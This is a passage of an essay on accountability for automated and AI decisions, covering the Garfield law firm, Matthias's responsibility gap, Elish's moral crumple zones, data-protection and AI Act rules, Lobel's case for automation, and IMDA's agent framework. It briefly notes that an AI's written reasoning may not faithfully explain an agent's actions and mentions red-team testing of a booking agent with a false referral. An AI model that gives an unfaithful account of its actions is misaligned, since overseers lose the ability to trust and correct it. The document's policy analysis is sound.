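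In May 2026 a freelance HR consultant used Garfield to win £7,000 in unpaid fees at Wandsworth County Court. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reports that she paid Garfield about £400 and that the other side had a solicitor and a barrister. The AI prepared the case, including the witness statements, but a human barrister argued it at the three-hour trial.

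By then the firm had handled more than 600 claims and recovered about £500,000, according to its own figures in Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026). These figures don't show how many people dropped a good claim or lost one because of a mistake in the paperwork, which Young needs to know before he replaces full checks with samples. Without this imperfect system, though, many of the clients would have had no lawyer, because few people will pay a solicitor hundreds of pounds to chase a £300 invoice.

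## How accountability limits full automation

Garfield's software prepares its clients' claims, but named solicitors are accountable for them. Many people would object to the same arrangement for refusing a loan or a disability benefit. They would say that somebody has to be accountable for such a decision, that a machine can't be, and that a person therefore has to make it. If they are right, decisions of this kind should not be fully automated, however rarely the machine is wrong.

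### Four demands

Accountability covers several demands that people usually make together. Suppose a benefits office lets software decide claims, and the software wrongly refuses a man his disability payment. He wants the office to explain the refusal, pay him and cover the late fees on his rent. If the office was careless, he also wants somebody to face consequences.

| Demand | What it takes | Does it need a person in every decision? |
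|---|---|---|
| Explain | Records of the facts and rules behind the result | Rarely, because the office can explain on request |
| Correct | Somebody with the authority to change the result | Only where a later correction would come too late or too seldom |
| Compensate | Money | No, the office or its insurer can pay |
| Sanction | A party that a court or regulator can fine, suspend or prosecute | No, an identified organisation or manager is enough |

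A caseworker who approved the refusal can describe what she read, but she may not know why the software recommended it. Asking the software may not help either, since IMDA warns that a model's written chain of reasoning may not faithfully explain what an agent did. The office needs good records and a system simple enough that staff can reconstruct its decisions from them. If the office still can't explain a refusal after a week's investigation, it shouldn't use the system for refusals, even if a caseworker approves each one.

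The office can pay compensation more easily than a caseworker can. Only a person can go to prison, but that person could be the manager who kept using a system she knew was faulty.

Correcting mistakes is the accountability demand most likely to require a person before a decision takes effect. Suppose the software handles 10,000 claims a month and refuses 1,000, including 200 from people who qualify. If a quarter of those 200 appeal and officials correct 90% of those cases, 45 people get their money and 155 don't. If a caseworker instead has to confirm each refusal and catches 60% of the mistakes, only 80 people lose out. She reads only the 1,000 refusals, because claimants the software approves don't need this protection.

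That is a good reason to have a person review refusals, but its strength depends on how many people appeal and how many mistakes the reviewer catches. Because this is an argument about risk, the office can settle it with the same figures it uses for everything else.

### The missing step

Someone can be accountable for a decision without making it, so the need for accountability does not by itself mean that a person must decide. Employers are often held responsible for mistakes by staff they have never met. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's wrong advice, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act will make a company responsible for a car that nobody is watching.

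A defender of the argument could add the premise that nobody can fairly answer for a decision they didn't make. This is plainly false when answering for a decision means paying compensation. It is more plausible for blame, because it seems unjust to blame someone for something they couldn't have prevented.

People often support the argument with a slide that supposedly comes from a 1979 IBM training course. It reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must never make a management decision. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces the picture to a Twitter post from February 2017, which *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (2023) dates to the 17th. Someone reportedly found the page among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding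 it. That doesn't prove much, because branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archives.

IBM's website now quotes the slide too, in Bonderud's *AI decision-making*. Bonderud credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" but gives no source, so IBM's use of the quotation doesn't confirm where it came from. The slide may well be genuine, but the evidence for it is a photograph and the word of the person who posted it. Bonderud also doesn't go as far as the slide does. He recommends keeping people in the loop, but accepts that this may mean occasionally reviewing how the AI's decisions turned out.

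### Matthias's responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) makes a more careful, philosophical case for the missing premise. He argues that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the maker transfers control to the user through the operating instructions. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down his house is therefore responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because no user expects a candle to do that.

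Machines that keep learning while people use them don't fit this scheme. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The building's owner didn't tell the lift to do this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The manufacturer also can't prevent every mistake without stopping the lift from adapting, because making mistakes is part of how it learns. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to be responsible, and calls this the responsibility gap.

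He doesn't think a human checker would close it. In another of his examples, a machine diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to confirm each diagnosis would defeat the purpose, since a clinic that had one wouldn't need the machine. In other cases the machine works too fast for a person to follow, or has more information than the person does. A supervisor who can't tell whether the machine is right has no more control over the outcome than the machine's maker does.

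The gap looks narrower once the four demands are separated. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but a law can make a company pay for harm without proof that anyone was to blame. The company can also be to blame for an earlier choice. A hospital that has measured its booking agent's error rate can't predict which patients the agent will fail, but it knows roughly how many and has chosen to accept those failures.

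Matthias anticipates this reply and rejects it because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but people are routinely held responsible for risks even when they couldn't know in advance who would be harmed. A factory that skips its brake tests is to blame for the resulting crashes, although it couldn't have predicted which cars would crash. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without proper warnings. The remaining gap is harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or tested for. Society can share the cost of that harm through insurance, as it does with other accidents.

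The technology has also changed. A typical language model's weights stay fixed while customers use it, so a buyer can test the version it will run, and the maker can't claim that the model changed itself after delivery. The model's answers are still hard to predict, which makes thorough testing more important.

### When the person in the loop takes the blame

Putting a person in the loop can produce the unfairness that worries Matthias. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes human operators who take the blame for a system's failure although they had little control over it. She calls them moral crumple zones because, like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, they protect the technology's reputation and the people who designed it.

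Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

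Rules for certifying equipment can shift blame in the same way. Elish explains that in aviation, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. The autopilot on Air France Flight 447 met that standard when it handed over to the pilots, who then stalled the aircraft, so under the certification rules only the pilots could have failed.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her, and the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car was off while Uber's system was driving. Within days the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and raised the possibility of charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

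The safety driver bore some blame even if her job was badly designed, since video showed her looking down shortly before the crash. Elish also describes a case in which people blamed the machine. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way of knowing that it had malfunctioned, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish's argument is about public blame, mainly in America, and she leaves legal liability aside. A court can divide blame more finely than a headline, as the jury in the Benavides case did when it put a third of the fault on Tesla.

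A firm can use the hospital's earlier figures to check whether it is building a crumple zone, where staff take the blame for a system's failures. Clerks who approve every booking and catch 80% of the agent's errors still miss 40 wrong dates a month, and each of those bookings carries the name of the clerk who approved it. But the hospital chose the agent, set the pace of work and accepted the 40 misses when it compared the costs. It can fairly discipline a clerk who never opens the referrals, but not one who works carefully and misses her expected share. It should put that policy in writing before any patient complains.

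### What control has to mean

If a signature isn't control, the word needs a better definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, took up the problem because many governments had agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over weapons without agreeing on what it was. A soldier who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. They propose two conditions, both of them necessary:

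- **Tracking.** The system responds to the facts and the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and would behave differently if those changed.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Good results don't prove that a system meets the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. A booking agent could likewise give early dates to urgent patients only because most of them came from one clinic with a distinctive form. Its error rate would be low, but it could give a late date to a patient with suspected cancer from another clinic. To detect this, the hospital would have to change one thing at a time in its test referrals, such as the form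 or the word "urgent", and check whether the date changes when it should.

The tracing condition extends an ordinary idea about blame. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and drive. Similarly, a manager who puts an untested agent to work on Monday can be responsible for what it does on Thursday while she is asleep. This kind of control doesn't have to be close in time or place, so full automation can satisfy both conditions.

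It can be difficult to decide whose reasons the system should track. An insurer's software might carry out management's wish to delay payments. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends, so a firm that meets their conditions has shown that it is in charge, but not that it behaves well. They also leave the required degree of reliability to be set for each purpose, and the obvious way to set it is by the severity and likelihood of harm.

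The tracing condition is also easy to satisfy on paper. They doubt that an official procedure requiring military commanders to understand autonomous weapons ensures that they understand them well enough. A commander would have to consider the weapon's accuracy, the civilians nearby, the law, the risk of hacking, the operators' training and whether anyone could switch the weapon off. The manager of outpatient bookings has an easier task, but the hospital should still ask her what the agent's error rate is, what its worst plausible mistake would be and how she would stop it. If she can't answer, the hospital has made someone accountable who doesn't understand the agent well enough to meet the condition.

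### Legal limits at any error rate

Full automation can be philosophically defensible if the system has a responsible owner. Several laws are more restrictive, and none of the four below exempts systems that rarely make mistakes.

| Rule | What it covers | What people must do | Can the system decide alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Step in on request where the contract or consent exception applies | Only under an exception |
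| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same kind of decision | Step in on request | Usually, but seldom with sensitive data |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk | Oversee the system, with the power to override or stop it | Yes, under supervision |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Administrative decisions by the federal government | Make the final decision at the two higher impact levels | At the two lower levels |

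Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can demand that a human step in, give their side and contest the result. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed applying the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

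In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had given a lender information about a loan applicant, whom the lender then refused. SCHUFA said that it merely supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be unable to get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would claim to have decided nothing and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

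The judgment bears directly on the hiring tool that ranked applicants and rejected 450 of them before a manager saw their applications.

Lending also shows why the law doesn't leave it to the company to score severity. An applicant whom the system wrongly refuses may lose the house she was trying to buy. Yet a consultant whom Bonderud quotes considers AI lending fairly low-stakes because at worst a borrower defaults and the lender has to sue, which is the worst case for the lender but not for the applicant.

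The UK inherited Article 22, then changed it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions by automated means if they tell people, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", so having an employee approve everything unread doesn't exempt the decision from the rules.

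The British change may make little difference to the hospital's booking agent, because the agent reads referrals, which are health data. Setting a date for a routine check-up probably isn't a significant decision, but delaying an appointment for suspected cancer by five weeks might be. To let the agent decide on such a delay alone, a British hospital would need the patient's explicit consent or a legal basis that includes a substantial public interest.

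Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each result, but when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

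These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The delay doesn't affect the GDPR, so lenders still have to consider its rules on automated refusals now.

The Canadian directive comes closest to a risk matrix. Federal departments answer a questionnaire that puts each automated system at one of four impact levels. These range from Level I, where effects are small, brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are very serious and irreversible. A system at Level I or II may decide without direct human involvement, but at Levels III and IV people must take part at defined points and a person must make the final decision.

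The level of human involvement therefore depends on something close to severity. Likelihood, the other axis of the grid, doesn't affect it, so an official has to make a Level III decision even if the software would make fewer mistakes than she does. This rule protects people from a department that underestimates its software's error rate. It also assumes that the official improves the result, but experiments on reviewers give little reason to take that for granted.

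### Lobel's case for taking people out

Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, thinks rules like Canada's often require human involvement in the wrong cases. In *Automation Rights* (2024), she points out that lawmakers are most eager to require a human in the loop when the stakes are highest, which is also when a worse decision-maker does the most damage. She argues that where automation outperforms human decisions, people should have a right to demand it and organisations a duty to provide it, and that in some cases the law should forbid people to intervene.

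Her argument depends on comparing AI with the people it would replace. She would compare how well they perform, how many people they can serve, how well they can explain themselves, how easily others can trace their failures, how fast they improve, and who is liable for them. Critics of AI often apply these criteria only to the machine. Caseworkers' reasons can be opaque too, and they may not know why they believed one claimant and doubted another.

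Lobel's examples include a California bill that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. The governor vetoed it in 2023 and a nearly identical bill in 2024. Lobel supports the vetoes, partly because a person who overrides the truck might make it less safe. She also wants legislators to address truckers' job losses separately, through measures such as retraining, so that a debate about employment isn't presented as one about safety.

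She cites aviation as a precedent for keeping humans out of the loop. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. This shows that regulators will require automation where it is more precise than a pilot. But the pilots are still in the cockpit and can take over. This is augmentation by supervision, so it is a weak precedent for removing people altogether.

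Some of the evidence on Lobel's side is also weaker than it looks. She repeats the figure that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, but the government report behind it says that its "critical reason" for a crash isn't meant as the cause. Woods's *Robophobia*, which makes a similar argument about prejudice against machines, cites Tesla's figure of one crash per 3.34 million miles with its driving assistance on, compared with one per 492,000 miles for American drivers in general, a roughly sevenfold difference. But Tesla's data leave out most crashes that don't set off airbags. Airbags go off in only 18% of police-reported crashes, and counting only those would give drivers in general about one crash per 2.7 million miles. That cuts Tesla's advantage to roughly 1.2 times, before allowing for the easier roads on which people tend to use the system.

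The Waymo results support Lobel better, because independent researchers have checked the comparison. If further data confirm the results, a law requiring a supervising driver in every such car would add cost and perhaps danger. It would be hard to justify that law by the need for someone to answer for a crash, because the company can do so.

### Dignity, contestability and legitimacy

Lobel's critics have objections that better accuracy wouldn't remove. One is that people deserve to have a human consider their case. Woods partly agrees, since some patients feel that doctors treat them with dignity and respect, and might benefit overall from preferring human doctors. But he adds that doctors' biases can lead them to miss disease in groups that medicine has served badly. A patient may reasonably trade some accuracy for a doctor who listens, but she should know how much accuracy she is giving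 up.

But this kind of respect takes time. A caseworker who spends 30 seconds confirming a refusal hasn't listened to the claimant. The benefits office could treat claimants with more dignity by automating the easy approvals and using the time saved to meet the people it is about to refuse.

Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision, is a more direct problem for Lobel. She opposes a general right to know that a decision came from AI, because disclosure can make people distrust systems that serve them well. But a loan applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her can't ask for the human intervention she is entitled to under European law. She may also waste her appeal persuading an official of her good character when the software had misread her income. If automated decisions are as good as Lobel expects, few will be wrong, and organisations can disclose their use of AI and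 correct those mistakes.

Legitimacy concerns who has the right to decide, and greater accuracy does not confer that right. Software might reach the same sentences as a judge more consistently, but the law gives the power of sentencing to a judge, who has to hear the defendant and give reasons in public. A client likewise has the right to decide whether to settle her case, even if a model could predict the verdict better than she could.

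Lobel replies that government agencies have a constitutional duty to govern well, and that an agency that takes eight months to decide claims, and decides similar ones differently, isn't legitimate just because people do the work. Her argument is persuasive for clearing old criminal records, one of her examples, where the law already defines who qualifies and the main obstacle is paperwork. It is much less persuasive for sentencing, where people disagree about the right answer and so can't measure whether a machine gets it right more often than people do.

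### Who answers for an agent

Where full automation is lawful, an organisation still has to say who will explain, correct, pay and face sanctions. AI agents make this harder because several companies may have built the parts. Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework for agents distinguishes the developers of the model, the providers of platforms and tools, the company that builds the finished system, the organisation that deploys it and the people who use it. The deploying organisation, and the people who oversee the agent for it, remain accountable for what it does. The framework then divides up the work:

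| Party | Main responsibilities | For the hospital's booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Meet contract terms on security, performance and data; disclose what the agent can do and how it handles data | Say how reliably it reads referrals and where it stores them |
| The deployer's leaders | Set goals, permitted uses and limits on data | Allow routine bookings but no cancellations |
| The deployer's product team | Design, test and monitor the agent; teach people to use it | Measure the error rate and check it each month |
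| The deployer's security team | Set safeguards and test them against attacks | Try to trick the agent with a false referral |
| Users | Complete training, follow the rules and report faults | Report a wrong date instead of quietly fixing it |

PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, divides responsibilities in a similar way for three agents that draft sections of internal reports. A use case owner confirms that the tool is suitable and remains accountable for its responsible use. A risk team advises on controls. The technical team watches for changes to the underlying model, so that users don't have to. Subject specialists check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it.

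Naming one owner matters because, as the consultant in Bonderud's article warns, sharing accountability often leaves nobody accountable. In PwC's arrangement, a specialist who misses an error in a draft has failed at her part of the job, but the owner still has to explain why the checks didn't work.

IMDA gives users fairly vague duties, such as "ethical and responsible usage", which a company could use to turn its users into a crumple zone. The framework partly guards against this by saying that users should have enough information to hold the organisation accountable, and that reviewers need the expertise to judge what the agent proposes. It also suggests that an agent's action should fail by default if the person who has to approve it can't be reached, which would keep a missed message from being treated as consent.

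The framework is guidance, so it can't determine who pays when a supplier's mistake harms a patient. It advises organisations to settle such obligations by contract and to reconsider the project if the contract leaves gaps. Suppose the hospital pays its supplier $50,000 a year and the contract caps the supplier's liability at that sum. If a faulty update sends out 3,000 wrong dates at a cost of $50 each, the total loss is $150,000. Before signing, the hospital should decide whether it or the patients would bear the $100,000 above the cap.
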